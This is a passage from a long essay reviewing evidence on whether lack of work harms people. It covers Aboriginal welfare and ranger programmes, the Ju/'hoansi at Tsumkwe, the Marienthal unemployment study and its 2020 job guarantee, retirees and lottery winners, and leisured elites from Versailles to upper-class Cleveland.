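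Pearson thought welfare had also corrupted sharing. The duty to share food with relatives had become a duty to buy them drink when the cheque arrived, and people who stayed sober had to hand their money to those who drank. He later argued that heavy drinking spreads like an epidemic and continues after its original causes have gone, so communities have to tackle it directly.

Basil Sansom's study of an Aboriginal camp on the edge of Darwin, which Keen summarises, supports part of this. Life in the camp revolved around alcohol, and anyone with spare cash faced constant requests for "help". Demand sharing can clearly turn one person's payment into alcohol for the group. But reciprocity persisted in the camp, where people who helped others built up a claim to later help and collected on it. Sharing had survived, though it now kept a drinking group going instead of feeding foragers.

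Jon Altman, an economist and anthropologist who has worked around Maningrida in Arnhem Land since 1979, blames dispossession and governments that took decisions away from local people. He also disputes that people without jobs are idle. Families at outstations (small settlements on their own land) hunt, fish, burn the grass to look after the country, and make paintings and carvings for sale. Altman regards all of this as productive work that employment statistics omit.

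His main example is the Bawinanga Aboriginal Corporation, which ran CDEP for about 600 people in Maningrida and its outstations. Altman says the payments worked there as a basic income, to which people could add whatever they earned. The corporation's annual turnover grew to more than $30 million. In 2012 it went into special administration, and it came out two years later deep in debt. Altman mainly blames the government's changes to CDEP, though he accepts there were other causes. Like most contributors to Jordan's book, he had publicly opposed those changes.

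Pearson and Altman both think people need to do something useful that others rely on, but they disagree about whether hunting on a government payment qualifies. Making people work for a payment did not restore reciprocity after CDEP, which counts against the simplest version of Pearson's argument. The later programmes demanded more hours for the same money or less, and gave communities less say. On the Anangu Pitjantjatjara Yankunytjatjara Lands in South Australia, Jordan links the move from CDEP wages to welfare payments with a fall in productive activity. However, Pearson had wanted ordinary jobs and Aboriginal authority over welfare, and the government delivered little of either.

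### Rangers and homelands

The best quantitative evidence for Altman's view concerns Indigenous rangers, who are paid to control weeds and fires and to protect sacred sites and endangered animals. Ranger work began under CDEP, and the federal government now supports more than 100 ranger groups.

Jones, Thurber and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between Participation in a Ranger Program and Health and Wellbeing Outcomes*, surveyed 43 rangers at a training camp in Central Australia and 160 other Aboriginal people from the region. Sixty percent of the rangers rated their life satisfaction 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 36% of the others. Having a job did not seem to explain the gap, because rangers were still about 1.6 times as likely to give one of the top two scores after adjusting for employment. The rangers were not unusually healthy either, since 35% had heart disease or diabetes,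 compared with 21% of the others.

A larger survey found a smaller difference. *Examining the Associations between Indigenous Rangers, Culture and Wellbeing in Australia, 2018–2020* (Wright, Yap and colleagues, 2021) compared 266 current and former rangers with more than 9,400 other Indigenous people. Rangers were about 30% more likely to be very satisfied with their lives, both in Central Australia and elsewhere. Time spent on ancestral land statistically accounted for between half and nearly three-quarters of the link, depending on how much time counted as a lot.

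Neither survey found a significant difference in psychological distress. Rangers seem more satisfied with their lives but no less anxious or depressed. Similarly, employed people in other studies are more satisfied than the unemployed but in about the same mood. The Central Australian result remained significant after the adjustments Wright and colleagues list, but these did not include employment. The evidence that ranger work is better than any other job therefore comes mostly from the 43 people at the camp. People who already speak their language and spend time on their land are more likely to become rangers, so some of their satisfaction probably predates the job.

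Rangers earn wages, however, so they can't show how people live without a job. Homelands offer better evidence because they have even fewer jobs than the large settlements. *Economies through Application of Nonmedical Primary-Preventative Health* describes a group who left the crowded government settlement of Papunya for their own country at Kungkayunti and took fewer risks with their health afterwards. Jones and colleagues cite a study of 298 people in the Northern Territory in which those who did more to look after their land, for example by burning grass or gathering bush food, were less likely to have diabetes, obesity or psychological distress. This link probably runs both ways, since healthy people find it easier to do such physical work.

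Kevin Rowley and colleagues followed adults for about ten years at Utopia, a former cattle station north-east of Alice Springs where people live in scattered outstations. They reported in 2008 that these adults' death rate was roughly 40% lower than that of Indigenous adults across the Northern Territory. Few of them had ordinary jobs. A community-run clinic visited regularly, and they had more exercise, better food and little access to alcohol. The study couldn't separate the effects of these advantages from the benefits of living on their own land.

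National death records show a similar pattern. *Recent patterns in chronic disease mortality in remote living Indigenous Australians* (2010) reports higher death rates among Indigenous people in remote areas than in very remote ones, where jobs are generally scarcer. Seriously ill people moving closer to hospitals may explain part of the difference. Even so, if a lack of jobs were the main cause of early death, one would expect higher death rates in the very remote areas.

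### Army wages at Tsumkwe

The Ju/'hoansi of Nyae Nyae, across the border from Lee's camp at Dobe, went from foraging to dependence within a generation. At the end of 1959 South Africa, which then governed Namibia, opened a post at Tsumkwe and encouraged people to move there, promising them medical care, jobs and farming lessons. Most did. Hundreds of people now lived in a place where wild food could support only a few families, so they relied on maize-meal rations and a handful of government jobs. South Africa also assigned much of their land to other peoples and to a nature reserve.

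The move disrupted the customs that had kept them equal. Someone who quarrelled with a neighbour used to join relatives at another camp, but at Tsumkwe everybody depended on the same rations, clinic and shop. Cash was also harder to share than meat. John Marshall, who had filmed the Ju/'hoansi since the 1950s, recorded the result in *N!ai, the Story of a !Kung Woman* (1980). In the film, N!ai's relatives bitterly accuse her of keeping the money she earned from another film crew to herself.

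In 1978 the South African army began recruiting Ju/'hoan men to fight Namibia's independence movement. About 150 joined and earned far more than anyone else in Tsumkwe. Much of the money went on alcohol. Drunken fights became common, some of them fatal, and people began to call Tsumkwe "the place of death". The Ju/'hoansi had killed each other before, as Lee's 22 cases show, but they had not had to live with several hundred other people, many of whom got drunk on payday.

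The soldiers' experience counts against blaming such troubles on idleness. They had a job, a timetable, comrades, rank and a good wage, which covers nearly everything on Jahoda's list, but drinking got worse after the army came. Their wages paid for much of the alcohol and made a few families rich among people who expected everyone to share.

From the early 1980s some families went back to their old territories. Marshall and his colleague Claire Ritchie helped them drill wells and buy cattle, and by the early 1990s there were about thirty small villages. The families got away from the worst of the drinking. They lived on a mix of wild food, gardens, livestock, pensions and government rations rather than by foraging alone. Lions killed their cattle, elephants wrecked their water pumps, and some people drifted back to Tsumkwe for its shop and clinic. In 1998 the Ju/'hoansi set up the Nyae Nyae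 Conservancy, which gave them legal rights over wildlife and an income from it.

### How much of the harm came from idleness

Utopia and the new villages at Nyae Nyae had very little paid work, but people there seem to have done better than those in the large settlements. The soldiers at Tsumkwe had paid work and did badly. These cases make it unlikely that the loss of jobs was the main cause of the drinking, violence and early death. Access to alcohol, crowding and control over one's own land appear to have mattered more.

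The comparisons are rough, though. Families chose to move to outstations, and some went because they hated the drinking. Their new homes were also further from the nearest bar, so it is nearly impossible to separate the benefits of owning land from those of being unable to buy beer. Many people at outstations kept busy with hunting, gardens or cattle, so their experience is evidence only that people can do without an employer, not that doing nothing is harmless.

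The effects of poverty and racism are even harder to separate from those of idleness, because nearly everyone in these studies faced both. No group of dispossessed foragers received a good income and equal treatment but no work. The closest comparison is with some American Indian nations, where regular unconditional payments have had better results. Aboriginal workers on the cattle stations had lost their land but still had jobs, so their experience could help separate the effects of conquest from those of idleness. Some later remembered their skill with pride, but nobody surveyed their health or satisfaction at the time in a way that would allow a fair comparison with the welfare years.

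Pearson's claim that unearned money is harmful in itself may therefore still be true. It is most convincing for places where people had cash, easy access to alcohol, relatives they could not refuse, and few other ways to earn respect. In such places a larger payment could buy more drink, whether it came from the welfare office or the army.

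## Marienthal and the study of unemployment

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, grew up around a single textile mill, which closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. By January 1932, 367 of the village's 478 families had nobody in work. The workers had lost their jobs but kept their homes, language and neighbours, so their case helps separate the effects of a lack of work from those of conquest. The Warlpiri and the Ju/'hoansi were living with both.

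Marie Jahoda studied the village with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, and her list of the latent benefits of work grew out of this case. In *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, they tried to close the gap between official statistics on the unemployed and newspaper stories about them.

### How the researchers worked

Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village. One of them, Lotte Danziger, lived there from early December 1931 to mid-January 1932 and did far more of the fieldwork than the book's three authors. Everyone on the team was expected to help the villagers as well as observe them. The team handed out second-hand clothes, taught dressmaking and gymnastics, and ran a free weekly clinic, taking notes on what people told them as they worked.

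The Marienthal researchers kept a file on every family and recorded the life histories of 62 people. Eighty villagers filled in time sheets for a day, and about forty families wrote down their meals for a week. The team also collected records of library loans, newspaper subscriptions, club memberships and sales at the Co-operative Store.

Near the end of the team's stay, one researcher noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The team then hid, timed the walkers with a stopwatch and counted their stops, which confirmed the impression. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on what people said about themselves.

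Some of the other methods would not pass an ethics review today. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) describes a case in which the team suspected a mother of making her family's meals look worse than they were. The doctor accused her of ill-treating her children, and she defended herself by explaining how she really fed them.

### More time and less activity

The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed half as many books from the free library. They stopped reading newspapers even when they were free, and left political organisations that no longer charged dues. Lazarsfeld called their free time a "delusive gift". People became unpunctual and could not say how they had spent the day. One man wrote on his time sheet, "In the meantime, midday comes around." According to a 1939 summary by the psychologist Oscar Oeser, 88 out of 100 men carried no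 watch.

The women had lost their wages but still had a full day's housework, so Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. This housework may be why the women walked faster than the men, though the men also had less reason to hurry.

The men still kept up some activities. In the village, 392 families had garden allotments and about 180 people bred rabbits, and labourers would walk for hours to a badly paid factory job. The loss of activity is clearest in reading, clubs and politics, which people had once done for their own sake.

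The researchers sorted families by attitude. "Unbroken" families still made plans and looked for ways to improve their position. "Resigned" families had cut their wants until they could just bear their situation, and "broken" ones had given up. The book splits the last group into the despairing and the apathetic. Published counts differ widely:

| Attitude | Share in Lazarsfeld's 1932 report (%) | Average monthly income (schillings) | Share in Oeser's 1939 summary (%) |
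|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 14 | 34 | 23 |
| Resigned | 47 | 30 | 69 |
| Broken | 39 | 23 | 8 |

The incomes are per adult man, with women and children each counted as a fraction of a man. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Oeser counted despairing families as unbroken if they were still resisting. The team also based its categories on a close study of about a hundred families. If these were the hundred families the team had visited to ask who needed clothes, they were probably poorer than the rest. By either count, more than three-quarters of the families were resigned or broken.

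### Poverty or the loss of work

Marienthal was also desperately poor. Families lived on about a quarter of normal wages, and one household of seven spent 88% of its relief money on food. A teacher recorded the lunches of 38 schoolchildren on the day before relief was due, and half of the children had only dry bread or nothing. When a cat or dog disappeared, its owner assumed somebody had eaten it.

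Relief also ran out. A worker could draw the regular payment for 20 to 30 weeks, then emergency assistance at about four-fifths of that rate for another 22 to 52 weeks. Anyone who did any paid work lost their claim to relief. One man lost his for earning a little money playing a mouth organ, and a woman lost hers for delivering milk in exchange for milk for her children. The rules therefore penalized some of the activity that the researchers saw disappearing.

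The incomes in the table suggest that money mattered a great deal, because the average unbroken family had only 11 schillings a month more than the average broken one. But despair can also cause poverty. Five of the 33 poorest families had become that poor because the husband had run away, become an alcoholic or turned to crime.

Jahoda nevertheless came to think that the lack of work caused much of the harm. When she went back late in 1933, Austria's new authoritarian government was pressing the unemployed into a "voluntary" work service. She opposed almost everything else about the government but supported the scheme, because she thought only work could counter the villagers' resignation. By 1982 she had developed this idea into her theory of latent benefits. Her best evidence from Marienthal is that people gave up things that cost nothing, such as free books and newspapers.

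The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts people mainly by making them poor. He argued that people without money can't carry out their plans or look ahead with confidence, and that this loss of control makes them miserable. Marienthal fits his theory too, since a man who expects his relief to stop in the spring may be too worried to read a novel, even a free one.

Peter Creed and Sean Macintyre tested the two theories on unemployed people in Australia. According to a 2026 review by Chan and colleagues, financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. But Creed and Macintyre questioned people only once, and someone who is already depressed may feel both poorer and less useful. Their results support using both theories but can't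 show how much harm each loss causes.

### The job guarantee of 2020

Ninety years after the first study, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024 and was open to anyone who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

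Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most worked for a new social enterprise, as carpenters, tailors, gardeners or renovators, at the minimum wage for their occupation. People could turn down a job without losing their benefits, but nobody did. One 60-year-old man who had applied for more than 600 jobs took a job documenting the history of Marienthal for the local museum.

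Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants into pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the earlier group had been offered jobs and the later group had only begun training. The earlier group's average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the later group. The earlier group also scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety.

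The survey measured each of Jahoda's latent benefits along with financial strain. Higher scores are better:

| Score from 0 to 1 | Still waiting for jobs | Already offered jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 |

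Every measure improved, as Jahoda would have predicted, but financial strain improved most, much as Fryer would have predicted. Only the improvements in financial strain and recognition met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and activity narrowly missed it. Time structure, the benefit people most associate with Marienthal, improved least. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the survey could easily have missed modest effects. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by the same two researchers, reports "large improvements" in all five latent benefits, which is more than the experiment can support.

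The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of the job from those of the extra income. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the additional €390 or so a month explains the gains, and a later survey partly supports them. They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. In February 2021, the first group of participants had €394 a month more than people in those towns and scored 0.12 higher on a combined measure of the benefits of work. A year later, all participants together had only about €136 a month more, but scored 0.13 higher. This is the best evidence in the trial that the jobs had benefits beyond the money, though it is limited because only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered.

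The income estimates have also changed. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version a journal accepted, gives an average gain of €102 a month at a public cost of €237. The smaller gain makes it harder to attribute the benefits to money alone.

People waiting for their jobs already felt better than the unemployed in the other towns. They placed themselves higher in society and were more likely to say their lives had improved in the previous six months. They had no wages yet, but they knew wages and work were coming. Fryer would attribute the difference to their being able to plan again, while Jahoda could attribute it to their expecting to be useful.

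Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that a German trial gave randomly chosen people €1,200 a month for three years, without providing jobs, and that their mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved considerably. Some of the improvement outlasted the payments. The brief also says that cash "does not by itself promote meaning", which is hard to reconcile with the improved sense of purpose. But the payments had almost no effect on employment, so most recipients who had jobs kept them. The trial therefore shows that money can do people a lot of good, but not that it can replace a job. Several American and Canadian trials, some with smaller payments, found weaker effects on mental health or none.

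The Austrian results have affected policy. Lehner and Kasy (2025), in *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment*, report that Austria's finance minister announced €50 million to extend the guarantee. A larger programme offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2025), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, found that the programme raised regular employment by 43 percentage points two years after it ended.

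### Retirees and lottery winners

Retirement usually hurts people less than unemployment does, which suggests that they don't simply need jobs. In one study that Chan and colleagues review, about 70% of retirees felt much the same before and after retiring, about 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved steadily. The study found no group that stayed worse off, though it covered only people who lived at least eight years after retiring. By contrast, Danish workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher death rate that year and an 11% higher one twenty years later.

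Choice accounts for part of the difference, since people forced to retire fare worse than those who retire willingly. In one study of mothers, those at home who wanted a job were the worst off, behind even those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

Social expectations matter too, and probably explain why unemployed people can become happier at retirement age. Across Europe, depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age. Unemployment does more harm in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone ought to work. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less when their partners, others in their household or many people in their region were also out of work.

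Retirement also has drawbacks. Studies that compare countries with different pension ages find that early retirement lowers cognitive ability. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, though those leaving poorly paid or physically hard jobs often gain some. Volunteering can help, though more than about two hours a week adds little benefit. But people choose to volunteer, and most of this research covers older adults, whose leisure other people usually see as earned.

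Studies of lottery winners suggest that many people want some work but less of it. Most winners in the Swedish and American studies kept their jobs, although the average prize was just under $400,000 in Sweden and $7.2 million in one of the American studies. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. People who saw work as central to their identity were more likely to stay in their jobs. Keynes expected something similar when he proposed a fifteen-hour week, but the winners cut their hours far less.

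Chan and colleagues conclude that payments such as a basic income are "highly insufficient" to keep people well without work. Research on retirement and choice partly supports this, since money can't give people control over whether they work or make others respect them. But Chan and colleagues left studies of basic income out of their review, partly because most recipients have jobs. The gains in purpose and life satisfaction in the German trial are a good reason to doubt so strong a conclusion.

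### Young men who wait

Young people without work may be unable to start the adult life that retirees have already had. Daniel Mains's *Hope Is Cut* (2012), an anthropological study, describes this problem among young men in the Ethiopian city of Jimma. Many had finished secondary school and spent years waiting for a government job. They could have carried loads or shined shoes, but were ashamed to do work their neighbours looked down on. Their families fed them, and they passed the days talking, watching films and chewing khat, a mild stimulant. Without a respectable income they could not marry or support their parents, so they remained dependants into their late twenties. They complained that they had too much time each day and that their lives were not progressing.

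In *Timepass* (2010), the geographer Craig Jeffrey studied students in the north Indian city of Meerut, many of them the sons of fairly prosperous farmers. They collected one degree after another while they waited for government posts, and called their hours at tea stalls "timepass". They felt left behind, but also made friends across caste lines and organised protests against corrupt universities. Some became political fixers. Unlike the men of Marienthal, these students had enough to eat, and many became more involved in politics.

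In both cities, young men suffered more from lacking rank and adult status than from having too little to do. They waited for particular jobs because some of their peers still got them. If nobody could get such a job, young people might stop waiting, but families would need another way to decide who was ready to marry and lead a household.

### When nobody has a job

Most research on unemployment compares people with and without jobs in a society where most adults work, so it can't show what happens when employment is no longer the norm. The recognition that participants gained in Gramatneusiedl, for example, may have depended on living among neighbours who respected people for having a job. The British results suggest that unemployment would be less shameful if it were widely shared, but even in the hardest-hit regions most adults were working.

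Marienthal came much closer to being a place where everybody stops working. Jahoda and colleagues found none of the extreme "mass neurosis" that others had reported among German vagrants, and suggested that a closed rural community can keep going longer. But being unemployed together did not keep the villagers active. Their clubs and party meetings emptied even though everyone now had time to attend. People with a secure income might have attended, but nobody could test that in Marienthal.

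Comparisons between individuals also leave out the loss of bargaining power. A few unemployed people can rely on a state that taxes everyone else's work, and on unions and parties that workers pay for. Marienthal's workers had often gone on strike, including in 1925, but after the mill closed they had no work to withhold. People there withdrew from politics, though many Marxists had expected mass unemployment to produce a revolution. The number who denounced their neighbours to the authorities rose every year.

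Lazarsfeld later worried about who might organise unemployed people. In a foreword to the book's American edition, quoted in NYPAN's *What Happens When Jobs Are Guaranteed?* (2022), he called it "quite probable" that Hitler's early movement had succeeded partly by housing unemployed men in barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. The Marienthal study offers little direct evidence for this, though the village's German nationalist clubs were already merging into a new local branch of the Nazi party.

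## Leisured elites, from Versailles to the American upper class

Keynes cited the idle rich, especially rich wives, as evidence for a coming "nervous breakdown". They are a useful contrast with the unemployed of Marienthal because they had plenty of money and nobody around them expected them to earn it. If poverty and shame caused most of the harm in Marienthal, the idle rich should have lived well without work.

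### Veblen on visible leisure

The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to rank above others. Other people can only respect wealth they know about, so the owner has to display it. He can do this by wasting money or by wasting time, since a man who plainly does nothing useful must be rich enough not to work. Veblen thought the upper classes cared most about avoiding productive work, because they associated labour with weakness and having a master.

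Few people see how a gentleman spends his day, so he also needs evidence of his leisure. Elaborate manners and knowledge of dead languages are good evidence because they take years to learn and earn no money. Acquiring them turns leisure into hard work, which Veblen calls "a laborious drill in deportment".

Veblen argued that economic growth can't end this contest, because everybody wants to be above everybody else. Someone who gets richer soon takes the new fortune for granted and starts comparing himself with people who have more. Keynes said much the same about relative needs thirty years later. Veblen considered rivalry the main motive for getting rich, though he accepted that people also want comfort, security and power.

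If a man had to work, his wife could display leisure on his behalf, which Veblen called "vicarious leisure." He observed that she was usually busy decorating, tidying and paying social calls, but that most of this served only to show she didn't need to earn money. He thought people naturally dislike futile effort, so those who must waste time prefer to feel useful while they do it. He suspected that some societies with charitable-sounding aims existed largely for this reason.

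Veblen supported his theory with a history of the leisure class. In the earliest stage, which he called savagery, people were peaceful and had no upper class. Then men took up war or hunting large game, came to despise the routine work that women did, and gradually became a class exempt from it. His examples of the first stage included the Andaman Islanders, the Todas of southern India and the Ainu of Japan. For later stages he used Polynesia, the Iceland of the sagas, and feudal Europe and Japan.

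This was a poor use of ethnography. Veblen did no fieldwork, and he treated different peoples as if they were earlier and later versions of one another. He admitted that most of his peaceful peoples might be "cases of degeneration from a higher barbarism", but thought they could serve as evidence anyway. If they had once had an upper class and lost it, they would have gone through his stages backwards, so they can't support his order of events.

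Later fieldwork also exposed a gap in Veblen's theory. Ju/'hoan men hunt large game, yet they have no leisure class. Veblen considered hunting or war necessary for a leisure class but never said it was enough, so this doesn't refute him. However, the neighbours of a good hunter insult his meat, which shows that people can stop prowess from turning into rank, a possibility Veblen largely ignored. His account of display doesn't depend on his stages of social evolution, and it is easier to test on leisured people whom somebody observed.

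### How Louis XIV used etiquette

French nobles once had armed followers and real power in their provinces. Some rebelled in the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, when Louis XIV was a boy. In *The Court Society*, the sociologist Norbert Elias tried to explain how Louis later controlled the nobles without having to fight them.

Nobles were under great pressure to attend the king at Versailles, where life was ruinously expensive (University of Oregon course notes, *From Week 3*). They had to spend according to their rank, whatever their income. A duke's house had to look like a duke's, not a count's. Many nobles went bankrupt as a result, according to Kirkus Reviews (1983). Ruined nobles had to move into the palace, where they depended on Louis for money as well as prestige and he could control them more easily.

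Nobles had previously judged each other by the age of their families, their wealth and their power at home, but at Versailles they judged each other by how close they were to the king. Louis showed who was closest every day by choosing who could watch him get up, walk with him in the gardens or attend him at bedtime. These favours cost him almost nothing, and because one noble's gain was another's loss, the nobles competed with each other instead of uniting against him. Elias called the palace a "gilded cage". Even the king ended up trapped by its etiquette, according to University College Dublin Press's summary of *The Court Society*.

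The duc de Saint-Simon, who lived at the court and wrote long memoirs about it, describes the honour of holding a candlestick while the king undressed, which he valued even though he could see it was trivial. Kirkus Reviews reports that after Saint-Simon fell slightly out of favour, the king gave him only one task in three years. In her essay for Asterisk magazine, *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier says he spent most of his life in legal disputes over matters such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes.

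Collier finds similar preoccupations in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was much more open-minded than Saint-Simon. She also cites the historian Antoine Lilti, who found that conversation in the famous Paris salons was overwhelmingly political gossip. But memoirs probably exaggerate how much nobles in general cared about such things, since those who found court life dull had less reason to write about it. Most French nobles never lived at Versailles, and many who did also commanded troops or governed provinces. The historian Jeroen Duindam argues that Elias overstated the king's control, because Louis needed the great families' cooperation too.

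Elias also saw a benefit in court life. Nobles who might once have answered an insult with a sword learned to control their tempers, and their manners gradually spread to the rest of society.

Elias and Veblen explain the rivalry differently. If Veblen is right, rich and idle people will compete for rank wherever they live. Elias's account suggests that the nobles competed so fiercely because one man controlled nearly everything they wanted, as the rulers of some oil states do today. Looking at a leisured group without a king can help distinguish between these explanations.

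### Rich wives in Cleveland

Susan Ostrander interviewed women from such a group for *Women of the Upper Class* (1984). She didn't name their Midwestern city, but Lord's *Wealth and social responsibility* (2004) identifies it as Cleveland. According to Collier, only one of the women had a job, and none had grown up expecting to need one. Their husbands worked, if only at managing the family's money. Temple University Press' *Women of the Upper Class* describes the women as economically and socially powerful, yet subservient to their husbands and to their duty to raise children.

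The upper-class women entertained, supported their husbands and made sure their children met suitable people to marry. This left them with a lot of time, especially once the children were at boarding school, and they spent much of it volunteering. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony, hospitals and charities, where they mainly asked other rich people for money. Most enjoyed it, some because it gave them more responsibility than they could have got in a paid job. About a third disliked the work but thought it was socially necessary.

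Several of the women doubted that their volunteering achieved much. Mrs. Holt, as Ostrander calls one influential community activist, said "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying", and seemed embarrassed to have said it. Mrs. Harper said that much of what she did was "busy work". This kind of volunteering fits Veblen's account of the leisure class. In Jahoda's terms, it gave the women status, social contact and regular activity, but left some of them unsure that they were part of anything useful. Still, the women mostly enjoyed their lives, and Ostrander's interviews give little support to Keynes's talk of a breakdown.

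Volunteering also helped them keep control. Many of the women did not want a charity's paid managers, or the people it served, to have much influence over how it was run. They all belonged to the same few clubs, which admitted only people the members considered "congenial". One woman from an equally grand family in another city still called herself an "outsider" twenty years after marrying into one of Cleveland's oldest families. Another told Ostrander that people go to private school partly "to be separated from ordinary people".

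Leisured people evidently don't need a king to become preoccupied with rank, since nobody in Cleveland handed it out as Louis did. But the women there were mostly defending a position they already had, and Collier finds them much nicer than the courtiers. This fits Elias's view that dependence on the king made the rivalry at Versailles worse.

An upper class can be just as exclusive when its men have jobs. *Betty Ann Tittle Tattle Reproduces the Upper Class* (Perry, 2008) examines 40 issues of a Kansas City society magazine published between 1924 and 1934. The men of this class worked, most often in finance. The magazine carried gossip about women who kissed a friend at tea and planned to vote against her club membership afterwards. The Depression ruined many of the families, but the clubs needed members' money and let in new people to replace them. The upper class's share of the city's population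 barely changed, from 0.322% in 1929 to 0.323% in 1938. The city's branch of the Junior League, a women's service organisation to which nearly all of Ostrander's subjects belonged, excluded Jews until 1971.

Lord interviewed 40 wealthy philanthropists in southern New Hampshire and southern Maine in 2002 and 2003. Some belonged to the sort of charitable elite that Ostrander describes, but others avoided it or had no interest in it, and gave to organisations that tried to reduce inequality. The study suggests that earlier researchers, who had worked mostly in large cities, had missed a type of donor. It relied on what donors said about their own aims, so it can't show how much good they did.

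### Collier's case against living through relationships

The economist Alex Imas expects that if machines do most other work, people will increasingly pay for human contact, in what he calls the "relational sector". Collier thinks this could make relationships the main source of people's identity and rank, as they were for courtiers, and that much would be lost. She thinks people need the respect of their peers, but not work, to live meaningful lives. For most of history, they got that respect by belonging to a family or group. But when people's dignity depends on their group, whatever one member does reflects on the others, so members watch each other closely and are careful about whom they let in.

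Her third example comes from Herbert Gans's *The Urban Villagers* (1962), a study of working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. Gans lived there from October 1957 to May 1958 (The West End Museum, *Herbert Gans*), shortly before the city began demolishing the neighbourhood as a slum. Most of the men had unskilled or semi-skilled jobs, which they regarded as a necessary evil. They cared much more about their "peer group" of relatives and old friends, who met in each other's apartments after work and talked late into the night. A man won respect by being loyal to the group and good at conversation.

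Gans thought the West Enders were more conformist than people in any suburb. Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of his book, says that a man who preferred serious television dramas to boxing could expect his friends to ridicule him. They also disapproved of anyone who saved money for himself instead of entertaining them properly. Boys bullied classmates who did too well at school. The West Enders were fairly equal, partly because, like the Ju/'hoansi, they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them. That distrust also made it hard for them to organise against the demolition. They lost their homes and scattered across Greater Boston, and many grieved for the old neighbourhood.

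Collier contrasts these groups with modern workers, who can earn respect for what they do, regardless of who their relatives are. She cites Pew surveys in which about 85% of Americans are somewhat or completely satisfied with their jobs. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss studied people returning to work after the COVID-19 lockdowns. They had liked having more free time, but most were very relieved to be back, and they most valued feeling competent and respected.

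Older interviews give similar results. In the late 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a government scheme for unemployed writers, recorded the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans. Collier reports that a 2025 analysis found work as prominent in these stories as family and community. People valued their skills, a job well done, and recognition from bosses and colleagues, even when the job was not a great vocation. The workers Studs Terkel interviewed in Chicago in the early 1970s were much gloomier, but they complained more about disrespect than about repetitive tasks. The happiest felt skilled, respected and useful.

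These interviews show what people get from jobs in a society that honours jobs, but not that only jobs can provide it. A good chess player can win a stranger's respect by beating him, even if the game is unpaid and they have no acquaintances in common. Collier compares employment with life in families and closed social circles, but gives little attention to games, crafts and other pursuits in which people can judge each other by skill.

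### Other reasons for the narrowness

The courtiers and the Cleveland women had privileges to defend. The courtiers lived on other people's labour, through rents, taxes and the king's gifts, and had inherited centuries of ceremony. Collier accepts that modern societies would start from a "much saner" position. The Cleveland women wanted to keep the poor from running charities, which would make little sense in a society without poor people. If machines produced enough for everyone, some of these reasons for exclusion would disappear. People could still compete for rank, as Veblen would expect, but being idle would not set anyone apart if everyone were idle.

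The West Enders had few privileges to defend, but they were poor and had jobs. Gans attributed much of their distrust to poverty. Their bosses exploited them, and groups hostile to their interests ran local institutions, so it was sensible to rely mainly on family and friends. He saw this attitude weakening as their economic conditions improved. If he was right, people with secure incomes might keep the close friendships without as much suspicion of outsiders. Ambitious people had also tended to leave the West End, which made those who stayed look more alike.

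Collier has a better argument about dependence, which she takes partly from Adam Smith. Smith thought that people in commercial societies could choose friends they liked because they no longer needed friends and relatives to protect and support them. A guaranteed income could preserve some of this freedom. But Collier points out that people who rely on their friends for all their respect and identity still can't easily risk offending them. The West Enders were afraid of losing their friends even though they earned their own wages.

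### Leisure that produced something

Some leisured people did work of lasting value. Henry Cavendish, the grandson of two dukes, paid for his own experiments and in 1798 published an estimate of the Earth's density within about 1% of the modern figure. Émilie du Châtelet, a French marquise who gambled heavily at court, translated Newton's *Principia* into French. Charles Darwin, who never needed a paid job, wrote in his autobiography that this had given him ample leisure and that bad health had saved him from the distractions of society.

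Cavendish and Darwin avoided much of the socialising that filled the days of courtiers and society wives. Florence Nightingale found this harder, and in the early 1850s she complained that women of her class never had half an hour to themselves without fear of offending someone. Her father eventually gave her an allowance, and she took an unpaid post running a small hospital.

Leisured people sometimes changed how they used their time. Alva Vanderbilt, later Alva Belmont, gave a very expensive costume ball in 1883 to win her family a place in New York society. Decades later she spent a large part of her fortune on the campaign for women's right to vote. In the arts, the rich were more often patrons than artists. Molière, who entertained Louis XIV's court, was an upholsterer's son who ran a theatre company for a living. Collier suspects most courtiers went to his plays to see who else was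 there.

People like Darwin were rare even among gentlemen with an interest in science. Most fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, were not scientists before it tightened its rules in 1847. Serious researchers must have been far rarer among the rich as a whole.

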